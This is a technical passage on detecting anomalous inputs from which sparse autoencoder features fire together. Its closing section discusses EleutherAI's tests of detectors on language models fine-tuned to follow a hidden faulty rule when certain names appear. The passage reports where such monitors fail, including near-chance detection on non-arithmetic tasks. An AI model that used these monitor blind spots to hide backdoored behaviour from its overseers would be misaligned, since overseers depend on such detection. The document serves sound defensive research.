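In about 61 percent of all pairs, both features fire at most 1,200 times per million tokens. If the two features in such a pair fired independently, they would be expected to fire together fewer than 0.3 times in the smaller sample. A billion tokens is enough for most pairs but still gives almost no counts for the rarest features, which may well be the ones a safety reviewer cares about.

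If a pair has never appeared in $n$ independent trials, we can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is below about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It holds because the chance of missing a pair with rate $r$ in all $n$ trials is $(1-r)^n$, which is close to $e^{-nr}$ and falls to 5 percent when $nr$ is about 3.

For 206,000 tokens, the bound is about 15 joint firings per million tokens. If each feature fires on 1 token in 10,000, that is roughly 1,500 times the rate expected from chance. The two features could share nearly 15 percent of their tokens and still have a 5 percent chance of never appearing together in the sample. With a billion tokens, the bound drops to 3 per billion, below the chance rate of 10 per billion, so the pair's absence is evidence that the features fire together less often than chance predicts.

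The rule is optimistic here for two reasons. First, it applies to a single pair chosen in advance, whereas a detector may look up any of 134 million pairs. For all the bounds to hold at once with 95 percent confidence, the 3 must be replaced by about 22. Second, the rule assumes independent trials, and tokens from the same document are far from independent, because a document about whales activates the whale features repeatedly. If the billion tokens come from a million documents, the effective number of trials is between a million and a billion.

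Even small gaps in the record can cause many false alarms, because each token has many pairs of active features. Fifty active features form 1,225 pairs. If only one in a thousand of the pairs on a normal token were missing from the record, and the gaps were spread independently, about 70 percent of normal tokens would still contain at least one missing pair. An alarm for any unseen pair would therefore go off on most of the text.

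### Smoothing and grouping

*Smoothing* adjusts the counts so that a pair with little data gets a neutral value. Let $c_{ij}$ be the number of tokens on which features $i$ and $j$ both fired, $n$ the number of tokens, and $p_i$ and $p_j$ the features' separate firing rates. If they were independent, one would expect $n p_i p_j$ joint firings. The record can store the smoothed ratio

$$R_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij} + \kappa}{n p_i p_j + \kappa},$$

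where $\kappa$ is a small constant such as 1. A value near 1 means there is no evidence that the pair is more or less common than chance.

With $\kappa = 1$, if the same two features never fire together in 206,000 tokens, the smoothed ratio is 1/1.002, or almost 1. If they never fire together in a billion tokens, it is 1/11, or 0.09, which marks the pair as rare. Smoothing also reduces the effect of coincidental joint firings. A single joint firing in the smaller sample is about 485 times what chance predicts, but the smoothed ratio is only about 2. Scores that add up evidence over pairs can use these ratios without treating every unseen pair as a warning.

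Smoothing stops the detector from treating a combination as rare merely because the record has too little data on it, but it doesn't supply the missing data. A detector with a small record and heavy smoothing will not flag most combinations of rare features, because its record can't show whether they are normal.

*Grouping* gets more information from the same data by counting similar features together. Dividing 16,384 features into 500 groups of about 33 leaves about 125,000 pairs of groups, roughly a thousand times fewer than the pairs of individual features. If each feature fires on 1 token in 10,000 and features in a group seldom overlap, the group is active on about 0.33 percent of tokens. Two independent groups should then be active together about twice in 206,000 tokens, and about a hundred times in 10 million.

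Grouping similar features loses detail. If all the months are in one group and all the holidays in another, "July" with "Christmas" counts as the same combination as "December" with "Christmas". A record could keep counts for both feature pairs and group pairs, using the group count only when there is too little data on the exact pair. Someone still has to decide which features are similar, and the dictionary can make that difficult.

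### How the dictionary distorts the record

More data won't correct errors that come from a mismatch between the dictionary and the model's own features.

**Dense features.** Some dictionary features are *dense*, which Sun and colleagues define as firing on more than 10 percent of tokens. A feature that fires on 30 percent of tokens will appear with almost every other feature, so its pairs are familiar and provide little information.

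Sun and colleagues have good evidence that dense features reflect something in the model, which is a reason not to delete them as flaws in the SAE. They removed the directions spanned by the dense features from Gemma's activation vectors and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, dense ones appeared again. Because dense features are active so often, they could be a constant source of interference for other features.

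Most of the densest features came in pairs with nearly opposite directions. An SAE's activations can't be negative, so it needs two features to represent both directions along a line. The two will almost never fire together, however common each is, but this isn't evidence of which concepts go together. Merging each pair into one feature that can be positive or negative would remove the problem.

Other dense features are harder to handle because their meaning appears to depend on the text, so a count of how often one fires with another feature adds together many unrelated combinations. One pair of opposite features in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations along such directions and asked a language model which of the two features the resulting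 text resembled. For the pairs where this worked best, the language model's verdict was unclear in 2 to 5 percent of cases when it compared the text with examples from the same document, and in 53 to 80 percent when the examples came from other documents.

Labels for features that fire often deserve extra suspicion. Smith and colleagues note that the usual average of label quality gives a poorly understood feature the same weight whether it fires constantly or hardly ever.

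**Split features.** An SAE may cover one concept with many dictionary features. This is clearest for a feature that needs more than one dimension, such as the circle on which some models seem to place the days of the week. Two perpendicular directions can represent every point on a circle, but a point halfway between them needs an activation of 0.71 from each, or 1.41 in total, while a direction pointing at it needs only 1. SAE training often penalizes total activation, so it tends to favour adding more directions.

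Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a more general version of this argument. When only a few directions may be active at once, the total number of directions needed to keep the error small grows exponentially with the dimension of the feature. They also placed a circle, a sphere and a helix in a 64-dimensional space and trained five standard kinds of SAE on them. Each SAE had 256 features, and the SAEs spread the shapes over tens to hundreds of near-duplicates. The data were artificial and the SAEs had a lot of spare capacity, so these numbers shouldn't be applied directly to a language model.

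Even modest splitting sharply lowers pair counts. Suppose two independent concepts each occur on 1 token in 1,000. They should appear together about 1,000 times in a billion tokens. If the SAE divides each concept into 50 equal slices, a given pair of slices should appear together only 0.4 times on average. Most of the 2,500 slice pairs will be missing from the record, even though the combination of concepts is familiar. Grouping near-duplicates would fix this. Dalili and Mahdavi propose building the groups into the SAE itself, so that each entry is a small multidimensional subspace. They report less splitting on GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, an open language model.

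**Absorbed features.** A specific feature can also fire in place of a general one. Suppose an SAE has one feature for animals and another for dogs, in perpendicular directions. If both fire at strength 1, the total activation is 2. If the dog feature turns to point along the sum of the two directions, it can rebuild the same vector alone with an activation of 1.41. Because training penalizes total activation, it may stop the animal feature from firing whenever the text mentions dogs.

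The record would then show "animal" and "dog" rarely firing together, so if both did fire on some input, a detector would flag a sensible combination. Absorption can also hide a combination. If text about animals and tax law is common but text about dogs and tax law isn't, the pair "dog" and "tax law" will look rare, although the animal feature would have fired alongside "tax law" if it had not been absorbed. Unlike near-duplicates, absorbed features may have quite different labels, so grouping by similarity can miss them. Dalili and Mahdavi say their method also reduces absorption.

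**Features that change between training runs.** Two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting values can learn different dictionaries. To measure this, Song and colleagues paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other so as to maximise the average absolute cosine similarity. The average was about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. This figure is favourable because they chose the settings that gave the most consistent dictionaries for each type of SAE. They cite earlier work where the overlap between two standard SAEs was sometimes as low as 30 percent.

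The agreement was worst for rare features. Those that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine of 0.51 with their counterparts, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent. Pairs with low cosines also had less similar descriptions. On a scale from 1 to 10, a language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions at 8.3 for pairs with a cosine above 0.58, and at 1.7 for pairs below 0.11. So the features that fire least often are the most likely to mean something else after retraining, and an operator who retrains the SAE has to rebuild the record.

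Two training runs can produce different dictionaries without either being wrong. In an artificial test with 80 true features and 160 dictionary features, the dictionaries matched the true features with an average cosine of 0.95 but matched each other at only 0.77. Because the dictionaries had more entries than there were true features, each run could learn different but equally good approximations of the same feature. Building records from several SAEs and comparing their alarms would show which warnings depend on the training run, but it would take several times as much compute.

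### Anomalies the dictionary has never seen

Charlie Steiner raised a more basic objection on an online forum. He argued that an SAE learns its dictionary from a dataset, so it can represent an anomaly only if that dataset contained it, which would make it a bad tool for detecting anything new. He wondered whether one could learn a dictionary without a dataset by sampling random activation vectors and using some measure of uncertainty to find those that are in-distribution for the model.

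One suggestion in reply was to look for inputs that the SAE rebuilds unusually badly, since a missing feature should leave an error. Erik Jenner, who researches anomaly detection, doubted that this needed an SAE, since an ordinary autoencoder, which compresses the vector into fewer numbers without requiring sparsity, might work as well and be easier to train. The response was that an ordinary autoencoder discards whatever lies outside a low-dimensional surface, while an SAE discards whatever a few dictionary features can't express. Which error is more informative depends on the network and the kind of anomaly.

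Jenner agreed that Steiner's point was important but saw two ways around it. One is to train the SAE on all available data, including untrusted data that may contain anomalies, and then use trusted data to learn which features are normal. The dictionary can then include features for the anomalies without anyone identifying them beforehand. This works only if the untrusted data is available before training and contains enough examples of the anomaly for the SAE to learn it. A handful may not be enough, given what Song and colleagues found about how SAEs treat rare features.

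Jenner's other reply is closer to the proposal examined here. An anomalous input may change the correlations among an SAE's known features even if the SAE was trained only on normal data, and these changes may be easier to detect among SAE features than among the raw entries of the activation vector. He offered this as a plausible idea without measurements, and he allowed that SAE features might be the wrong units for detecting anomalies.

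This reply seems right for interference between known features. The hand-drawn mixture of a 3 and a 0 caused an error even though it involved only familiar features. Steiner's objection still applies when part of an input has no counterpart in the dictionary. The missing feature's direction will overlap with those of some known features and change their readings. A record of pairs may catch the result if it is an unusual combination, but the result can also look ordinary, which limits what the absence of a warning can guarantee.

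## Scoring an input by which features fire together

A detector needs a rule that uses the record to turn the features active on a token into one anomaly score. The obvious rule looks up every pair of active features and combines the results. Different rules give quite different scores, and some respond mainly to rare features or to gaps in the record rather than to unusual combinations.

### Three pairwise scores

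Let $c_i$ be the number of the record's $n$ tokens on which feature $i$ fired, and let $c_{ij}$ be the joint count, as before. The crudest score is the *number of unseen pairs*, the active pairs with $c_{ij} = 0$. It gives the same weight to a pair expected 50 times by chance as to one expected 0.002 times.

*Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) corrects for this by comparing the observed number of joint firings with the number expected if the two features were independent:

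$$\mathrm{PMI}_{ij} = \ln \frac{c_{ij}}{c_i c_j / n}.$$

A value of zero means that the features fire together as often as chance predicts, and a negative value means that they do so less often. The logarithm is minus infinity for a pair with no joint firings, so a practical detector would use the logarithm of the smoothed ratio $R_{ij}$ instead. If the smoothing constant is 1, such a pair with $e$ expected joint firings has $-\ln R_{ij} = \ln(1 + e)$.

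The *average negative log-likelihood* measures how hard it is to predict each active feature from another. It averages $-\ln p(j \mid i)$ over the active pairs, where $p(j \mid i) = c_{ij}/c_i$ is the share of feature $i$'s tokens on which $j$ also fires. If $p_j$ is the share of all tokens on which $j$ fires, then

$$-\ln p(j \mid i) = -\ln p_j - \mathrm{PMI}_{ij}.$$

The term $-\ln p_j$ depends only on how rare feature $j$ is. When two features fire together as often as chance predicts, a feature that fires on 1 token in 100,000 adds 11.5 to the pair's score, while one that fires on 1 token in 200 adds 5.3. The more common feature would have to fire with its partner 500 times less often than chance predicts to score as high. This sensitivity to rarity helps to spot text on an unfamiliar subject, which often activates rare features, but PMI is better for detecting unusual combinations.

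### Why one unseen pair cannot be the alarm

With 50 active features per token, an alarm for any unseen pair would go off on most normal text, and the problem grows quickly with the number of active features. A token with 100 active features has 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 active pairs. If 0.1 percent of them are missing from the record, a normal token has about five unseen pairs. If the gaps are also independent, fewer than 1 percent of normal tokens have none.

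Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. To keep the false-positive rate below 1 percent, the threshold would have to be 12 unseen pairs, but a token with one genuinely unusual pair would have about six, which is well within the normal range. Averaging over all pairs has the same weakness. One pair with a rarity $-\ln R_{ij}$ of 2.8 among 4,949 ordinary ones raises the average by less than 0.001. Averaging only the ten or so most extreme pairs would work better for detecting single unusual pairs.

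In practice, unseen pairs are not independent. A very rare feature may have no recorded joint firings with any of the other 99 features on the token, which adds 99 unseen pairs. The count would then mostly detect rare features. It could still detect a token that mixes two subjects, since ten features for one subject and ten for another make 100 unseen pairs if the two groups have never fired together. But a false activation may need only two or three features that overlap with the same absent one, and these would add at most three unseen pairs.

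### Combinations that pairs do not capture

Suppose that features A, B and C each fire on 1,000 of a million tokens, and that any two of them fire together on 300. By chance, each pair would fire together on only about one token, so each pair has a PMI of 5.7. Yet all three may never have fired together, whereas they would have done so on about 90 tokens if B and C were independent on A's tokens. A score that adds up the pairwise PMIs would still rate a token with all three features as very typical.

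Looking up triples would reveal this, but 100 active features form 161,700 triples, so gaps in the record would be an even bigger problem than for pairs.

Pairwise scores also ignore features that should be active but aren't. If B fires on 95 percent of A's tokens, A without B is unusual, but a score computed only from active pairs won't reflect this. One could add $-\ln 0.05$, or about 3, to the score when B is missing. This would make sense only for features that almost always fire with A, because thousands of features are inactive on any token and their small contributions would together outweigh the rest of the score.

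### Rarity and leakage rank pairs differently

Suppose that, over a million tokens, feature A fires 10,000 times and feature B fires 5,000 times. If they were independent, they would fire together about 50 times. They fire together only twice, which gives a PMI of −3.2, or −2.8 after smoothing. Suppose also that the direction of a third feature, T, has a cosine of 0.30 with A's and 0.35 with B's. When A and B are both active at strength 1, they add 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.65 to the reading of T. With a cut-off of 0.5, A and B would activate T together, but neither would alone. At strength 0.7 they would add only 0.46, so the detector needs the strengths as well as the list of active features.

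Features C and D each fire as often as A and B, but never on the same token in the record. Each has a cosine of 0.01 with T, so together they leak only 0.02 into it. A detector that measures rarity would rank the pair C and D above A and B, while one that measures leakage would rank it far below.

Most rare pairs probably resemble C and D. In the Gemma Scope dictionary that Wilkinson and Anley measured, a feature's 27th closest neighbour had an average cosine of 0.25 with it. Each feature's 27 closest neighbours form 351 pairs, so 65,000 features give about 23 million pairs whose members would both leak at least 0.25 into the same third feature. That is roughly 1 percent of all pairs in the dictionary. This estimate is rough because it starts from averages. But unless rare pairs are much more likely than others to be in that 1 percent, an alarm based only on rarity will mostly flag pairs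 that don't combine to activate anything.

A score could use both quantities. Let $\ell_i = z_i (u_T \cdot d_i)$ be the leak from active feature $i$ into T, where $z_i$ is the feature's strength, $d_i$ is its dictionary direction and $u_T$ is the direction the SAE uses to read T. Let $L_T$ be the sum of these leaks, $w_i = \max(0, \ell_i)$ the positive part of each, and $r_{ij} = \max(0, -\ln R_{ij})$ the rarity of a pair. Then

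$$S_T = \max(0, L_T) \times \frac{\sum_{i<j} w_i w_j r_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j} w_i w_j},$$

with $S_T$ set to zero if fewer than two features leak positively. The fraction is an average rarity, weighted towards pairs in which both members contribute to the leak. If A alone caused the leak, an unusual partner that added nothing would not raise the score.

The table applies the formula to four pairs. E and F have the same cosines with T as A and B do, but they often fire together. G and H also have those cosines but fire only 100 times each.

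| Pair | Expected joint firings | Observed | Rarity | Leak into T | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50 | 2 | 2.8 | 0.65 | 1.84 |
| C and D | 50 | 0 | 3.9 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| E and F | 50 | 500 | 0 | 0.65 | 0 |
| G and H | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.01 |

The formula is an untested sketch, and the last two rows show its weaknesses. It gives E and F a score of zero on the assumption, possibly false, that training has dealt with their effect on T. G and H score close to zero only because the record has too little data on them. Reporting the leak and the rarity separately would be safer for a reviewer deciding whether to trust T's label, because a large leak would remain visible when the rarity is unknown.

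The leak also covers some of what pair counts miss. Leaks add up feature by feature, so a reviewer can calculate $L_T$ for three or more features without a record of triples. The calculation also takes little compute, because it needs only the overlaps between features that read as active, and 100 active features have 9,900 such overlaps.

### A measure that combines overlap with joint firing

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, combine similar ingredients for a different purpose. They define the *effective interference* between dictionary features $i$ and $j$ as

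$$I_{ij} = \rho_{ij}\, \pi_{ij}\, M_{ij},$$

where $\rho_{ij} = d_i \cdot d_j$ is the overlap between the two directions, $\pi_{ij}$ is the share of tokens on which both features fire, and $M_{ij}$ is the average of $z_i z_j$ on those tokens. The measure does use joint patterns, since $\pi_{ij}$ and $M_{ij}$ depend on both features being active on the same token. But it describes a whole dataset, and Costa and Tolooshams didn't test it as an alarm for individual inputs.

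Effective interference would rank rare combinations too low if someone used it as a score. Suppose A and B have a cosine of 0.5 and fire together at strength 1 on 2 tokens in a million. Their effective interference is 0.000001. A pair with a cosine of 0.02 that fires together at the same strength on 500 tokens in a million has a value ten times larger. A pair that never fires together gets zero, however much the two features overlap. Like compositional interference, the measure also leaves out overlap with an absent feature such as T.

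The experiments are more useful to the proposal than the measure. Costa and Tolooshams trained four kinds of SAE on activation vectors from Pythia-160M, with 16,384 features and about 40 active per token. In the most restricted version, each feature used the same direction to read the activation vector and to rebuild it, with no bias, the constant that an SAE normally adds to a reading. During training, overlap across the whole dictionary increased, but effective interference fell from an early peak. Features that often fired together strongly had become nearly perpendicular, so the growing overlap must have been mostly between features that rarely fired together strongly.

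They also prove a simple version of this result. When exactly two overlapping features are active, a sufficiently small training step makes their directions closer to perpendicular, unless the two contribute identical vectors. Training doesn't directly reduce the overlap between features that never fire together. The proposal's first claim depends on this arrangement, with little overlap in familiar combinations and more in unfamiliar ones. However, the finding is about the SAE's dictionary, and the network's own directions may follow a different pattern.

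The arrangement changed when the SAEs could learn separate directions for reading and rebuilding. Many pairs that often fired together then had rebuilding directions with positive overlap, but $u_i \cdot d_j$ stayed close to zero, so the SAEs could read each feature without much disturbance from its usual partners. A leak calculation should therefore use $u_T \cdot d_i$, as the formula above does, because the cosine between two rebuilding directions can greatly overstate how much one feature affects the other's reading.

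A further result shows how an unusual combination can upset a reading. When an SAE uses one direction for both jobs but has a bias, the bias can offset interference from other features. If the SAE rebuilds the activation vector well, feature $i$'s bias should be about

$$b_i \approx -\sum_{j \neq i} \rho_{ij}\, \mathbb{E}[z_j \mid i \text{ active}],$$

which is minus the average interference that feature $i$ receives when it is active. The biases that the SAEs learned were close to this prediction. The average difference was 0.04 to 0.05 for two of the four kinds of SAE and 0.11 to 0.14 for the other two.

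A constant bias can cancel only the average interference, so it will be wrong whenever a feature occurs with unusual partners. Suppose T's usual partners add 0.4 to its reading, and T has a bias of −0.4 to cancel this. The leak of 0.65 from A and B then produces a reading of only 0.25, so T stays off. But if T is present at strength 1 without its usual partners, its reading is 0.6 instead of 1. If T's usual partners instead lowered its reading by 0.2, its bias would be +0.2, and A and B would raise its reading to 0.85. So the same unusual pair can be harmless or harmful depending on which features T usually occurs with, and a detector that ignores the bias will get some cases wrong.

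### A detector that counts pairs across layers

Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, tested a pairwise score on real text. They wanted to stop a language model used for one purpose from answering requests outside that purpose, so "normal" means text from the chosen domain. They used Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters and an SAE with about 16,000 features at each layer. For each input, they averaged each feature's activation over all tokens, dropped features that fire very often in general text, and kept the ten strongest of the rest.

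The ten features at one layer and the ten at the next form 100 pairs. From the normal inputs, Shaheen and Mendelson counted how often each pair occurred and estimated

$$p(j \mid i) = \frac{C(i,j) + \alpha}{N(i) + \alpha D},$$

where $C(i,j)$ is the number of inputs containing feature $i$ at one layer and feature $j$ at the next, $N(i)$ is the sum of these counts over all $j$, $D$ is the number of features and $\alpha$ is a smoothing constant. The anomaly score is the average of $-\ln p(j \mid i)$ over the 100 pairs, averaged again over the layers. It is an average negative log-likelihood, so it rises for rare features as well as rare pairs. Dropping the most frequent features removes many uninformative pairs but doesn't change this.

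A simpler version of the method gives some evidence that combinations carry extra information. It scores an input by the share of its features, or of its combinations of features from consecutive layers, that had occurred in the normal data. The average AUROC over 12 comparisons was 0.845 for single features, 0.916 for pairs and 0.913 for triples. This is the most direct comparison of single and joint patterns among the 2026 detection studies discussed here, but it doesn't isolate the effect of combinations. Any pair that contains a new feature is itself new, so the pair score also depends on how many single features are new. A cleaner test would use only inputs whose features had all appeared individually in the normal data.

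For the full method, Shaheen and Mendelson compared their score with a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable a text becomes after fine-tuning the model on the normal domain. The table gives AUROCs for the smaller model.

| Normal data | Unfamiliar data | Pairs across layers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (online discussions) | SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 0.978 | 0.999 |
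| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB (film reviews) | 0.917 | 0.998 |
| One AG News topic, averaged over four | The other topics | 0.920 | 0.765 |
| SNIPS, five kinds of request | Two other kinds | 0.970 | 0.975 |
| ROSTD, known kinds of request | Requests outside them | 0.953 | 0.973 |
| CLINC150, 150 kinds of request | Requests outside them | 0.739 | 0.866 |

The pair score performed best only on AG News, for both sizes of model. On IMDB, the AUROC was high, but the detector had to flag 62 percent of the normal texts to catch 95 percent of the film reviews. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute the poor result on CLINC150 to the dictionary, whose features are too coarse to separate 150 narrow kinds of request.

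Using more features made the detector worse. On AG News, the average AUROC fell from 0.928 with the ten strongest features per layer to 0.908 with the strongest 128. The drop fits the worry that an unusual pair gets diluted among thousands of ordinary ones, since 128 features per layer form over 16,000 pairs between two layers. Two models that were more complicated and could learn longer patterns across layers did no better than pairs.

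Shaheen and Mendelson also partly test Erik Jenner's suggestion that anomalies may be easier to detect among SAE features than among raw activations. One of the more complicated models had an average AUROC of 0.912 on AG News with SAE features and 0.753 with the strongest raw entries of the activation vector. They tried only one way of simplifying the raw vectors, so a method suited to dense data might have done much better with them.

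Some of the detector's apparent mistakes were sensible. When the normal topic was business, it gave low anomaly scores to articles about technology companies' earnings, which the dataset labels as science and technology. This suggests that it detects changes of subject, as intended. The result provides no evidence about interference, because features at different layers are never in the same activation vector. The detector also averages over tokens, so two features can form a pair without ever being active on the same token.

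### Image detectors that compare single features

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* introduces SAID, a method for detecting unfamiliar images. SAID takes the class that an image classifier predicts, such as "tabby cat", and measures the cosine similarity between the image's SAE activations and the average activations of training images in that class. It averages this similarity over several layers. With a vision transformer, SAID's average AUROC on eight sets of unfamiliar images was 0.924, against 0.894 for the best existing method in the comparison. When the threshold let 95 percent of familiar images through, SAID missed 26 percent of the unfamiliar ones. With ResNet-50, an older type of network, SAID's AUROC was only marginally higher than its closest competitor's, and it missed slightly more unfamiliar images.

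SAID stores an average for each feature in each class but no statistics on pairs of features, so it cannot detect some unusual combinations. Suppose half the images in a class activate features A and B at strength 1, and the other half activate C and D. The class average is 0.5 for all four features. An image with A and C, a combination that never occurred in training, has the same cosine similarity to this average (0.71) as an ordinary image with A and B.

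The detector can still respond to unusual combinations of features from different classes. The compressed branch classified the hand-drawn mixture of a 3 and a 0 as a 5. Compared with the average for 5, the mixture would look very unusual before compression but might look much more normal afterward. The detector therefore has to read the features before interference alters them, and nobody may know where to do that in a large network.

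Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, also compare an image with the average for its predicted class. They trained an SAE with 7,680 features, 128 of them active at a time, on the vector that a vision transformer uses to summarise an image. For each class they selected the 15 percent of features with the highest average activation. They scaled the image's activations on those features, and the class averages, so that each list summed to 1. If $P_i$ is the image's share for feature $i$ and $Q_i$ is the class's share, the anomaly score is

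$$\sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i},$$

the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two lists match. Unfamiliar images tended to activate the main features of their predicted class, but more weakly and with the activation spread more evenly. That could mean that the features were firing falsely or that the images really did share some properties with the class, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

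This score also uses no pair statistics, and it ignores every feature outside the selected 15 percent. An image with a perfect profile for its class would still score zero if it also activated several features from an unrelated class, as long as they didn't push any of the selected features out of the 128 active ones. SAID would detect the extra features because they would lower the cosine similarity, from 1 to 0.71 if they were as strong in total as the features that matched the class average.

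With ImageNet as the familiar data, Oh and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.873. When their detector accepted 95 percent of familiar images, it missed an average of 41 percent of unfamiliar ones, the lowest rate in their main comparison. The rate varied from 18 percent for iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals to 82 percent for a set designed to resemble ImageNet closely. With the smaller CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the detector missed 45 percent on average, compared with 40 percent for the best competing method.

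Their appendix also compares the score with two newer detectors that fit Gaussian models to the network's original vectors, without an SAE. Averaged over the same five ImageNet tests, these detectors missed 39 and 40 percent of the unusual images, slightly fewer than the SAE method missed. The SAE makes it easier to see which features made an image look unusual, but these results give little reason to think it is needed to detect unusual images.

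## Scoring an input with a model of normal activations

Counting pairs ignores how strongly each feature fires and needs a lot of data. A *density model* instead estimates how probable a whole activation vector is under normal data and gives improbable vectors a high anomaly score. It can detect an unusual combination of strengths even when each feature is common on its own. Many density models also work directly on the network's raw activation vectors, so they don't need an SAE.

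### Mahalanobis distance

The simplest density model describes normal data with a single Gaussian, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. Fitting one means estimating the average vector $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which lists the variance of each entry on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of entries everywhere else. The *Mahalanobis distance* $D$ of a vector $x$ from the average is given by

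$$D(x)^2 = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu).$$

In words, it measures how far $x$ lies from the average compared with how much normal data varies in that direction.

Suppose that two features each have an average strength of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and that their strengths have a correlation of 0.9. One input has strengths of 6.5 and 6.5, and another has 6.5 and 3.5. Each of these values is 1.5 standard deviations from the average, which is unremarkable. If $s$ and $t$ are the two deviations in standard units and $\rho$ is the correlation, the formula becomes

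$$D^2 = \frac{s^2 - 2\rho s t + t^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

This gives 2.4 for the first input and 45 for the second. If the data were Gaussian, about two in ten billion normal inputs would score above 45.

A *diagonal* covariance matrix keeps the variances and sets every covariance to zero. Without the correlation, both inputs get a squared distance of 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5. More than a tenth of normal inputs would exceed that, so the diagonal version misses the unusual combination.

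### Covariance among sparse features

SAE features rarely behave like those two, because they are zero on most tokens. If features $i$ and $j$ have strength 1 whenever they are active, their covariance is $p_{ij} - p_i p_j$, where $p_{ij}$ is the share of tokens on which both fire. The covariance matrix therefore stores the same information as the pair counts, but it subtracts the chance rate from the observed rate, whereas PMI uses their ratio. This difference is large for rare features.

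Features A and B in the earlier example fire on 1 percent and 0.5 percent of tokens. They fire together on 2 tokens in a million, when chance predicts 50. Their covariance is −0.000048, a correlation of only −0.007, so a full covariance matrix hardly reflects how rarely they fire together. It is much more useful for detecting when a feature fires without its usual partner. Suppose that features P and Q each fire on 1 percent of tokens and fire together on 0.95 percent. The table shows squared distances calculated from the two features in each pair.

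| Token | Full covariance | Diagonal covariance |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both fire, which is rare | 300 | 298 |
| P and Q both fire, as usual | 102 | 198 |
| P fires without Q | 1,025 | 99 |

The diagonal version ranks the last two tokens in the wrong order. So Mahalanobis distance on SAE features can detect when a feature's usual partner is missing, which scores based on active pairs miss. But it is poor at detecting two rare features that are not normally active together, which is the main case the proposal addresses.

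The covariance matrix of raw activation vectors mixes together the covariances of all the features. For a layer with 4,096 entries, the matrix has about 8.4 million distinct numbers, while 16,384 features form 134 million pairs, so many different patterns of joint firing would produce the same matrix. A large distance shows that the vector is unusual but not which features made it so. Estimating the matrix also takes well over 4,096 normal vectors. With fewer than 4,096, the sample doesn't vary in some directions, and $\Sigma$ has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to every variance.

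### Other models of normal activations

A *Gaussian mixture* describes normal data as a blend of several Gaussians, each with its own average and covariance:

$$p(x) = \sum_k \pi_k \, N(x;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of the data that belongs to component $k$. The anomaly score is $-\ln p(x)$. A mixture can represent combinations even when each component has a diagonal covariance. In the earlier example that SAID couldn't detect, half of the images activate A and B and the other half C and D. With one component for each half, an image with A and C gets a low probability because it is far from both averages.

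The *local outlier factor* keeps the normal vectors instead of fitting a shape to them. It compares the density of normal vectors around a new vector with the density around that vector's nearest neighbours. A typical vector scores about 1. If a vector's nearest neighbours are about 2 units away, but their own neighbours are only 0.5 units away, it scores about 4.

A *normalizing flow* is a neural network $f$ that one can run backwards. Training adjusts it until normal activation vectors, after passing through it, follow some simple distribution $q$. The probability density of the original vector is then

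$$\ln p(h) = \ln q(f(h)) + \ln \left| \det J_f(h) \right|,$$

where the last term corrects for how much $f$ stretches or squeezes the space around $h$. A flow can learn relations among many entries that a covariance matrix can't express, though it needs more training and can go wrong in ways that are harder to check.

*Reconstruction error*, the distance between an activation vector and the SAE's copy of it, can also serve as a score. An SAE with directions for A and B can usually rebuild their sum accurately, even if A and B rarely occur together. The error therefore mostly reveals features missing from the dictionary.

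### Language models with a hidden faulty rule

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (EleutherAI, April 2025) tested most of these scores on language models. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on short questions, each paired with a character's name. The models learned to answer correctly for names that belonged with "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule for names that belonged with "Bob". The questions covered five kinds of arithmetic and subjects such as science, city populations and the sentiment of a text. A detector that had seen only the model's normal mode had to recognise when the model was in its faulty mode.

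An earlier version of the task used only the two names. EleutherAI's *MAD Research Update* (mechanistic anomaly detection) reports an average AUROC of 0.95 on it. A detector could do well on that version just by checking whether "Alice" was in the prompt, so the researchers expanded the list to 16 names of each kind. They fitted the detectors on the easiest quarter of the questions, using four of the Alice-like names, and tested them on the hardest quarter with twelve other names of each kind, so even the normal test inputs contained unfamiliar names and harder questions. On every dataset except modular addition, the longer list of names made detection worse or left it no better.

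The table shows the results for Llama when detectors learned only from the trusted questions. The last two columns average the scores for the individual datasets.

| Score | All ten datasets | Five arithmetic | Five others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor, raw activations | 0.762 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Mahalanobis, raw activations | 0.741 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Mahalanobis, output of a normalizing flow | 0.737 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
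| Number of SAE features never seen in trusted data | 0.737 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Diagonal Mahalanobis, SAE features | 0.729 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Density under a normalizing flow | 0.581 | 0.66 | 0.50 |

An average AUROC of 0.74 does not describe how any detector here performed on a typical dataset. The best ones were nearly perfect on arithmetic and close to guessing on everything else.

On the hard questions about science, hemispheres and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another), Llama hadn't learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name, so there was nothing to detect. The researchers intended to exclude such cases, but the 0.741 average covers all ten datasets. Without those three, the average for Mahalanobis distance on raw activations rises to 0.857. The population questions had a different problem, because the correct answer was always "true"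 in the easy set and always "false" in the hard one. The detectors failed most clearly on sentiment, where Llama had learned the faulty rule but Mahalanobis distance reached only 0.541 and the count of new SAE features 0.454.

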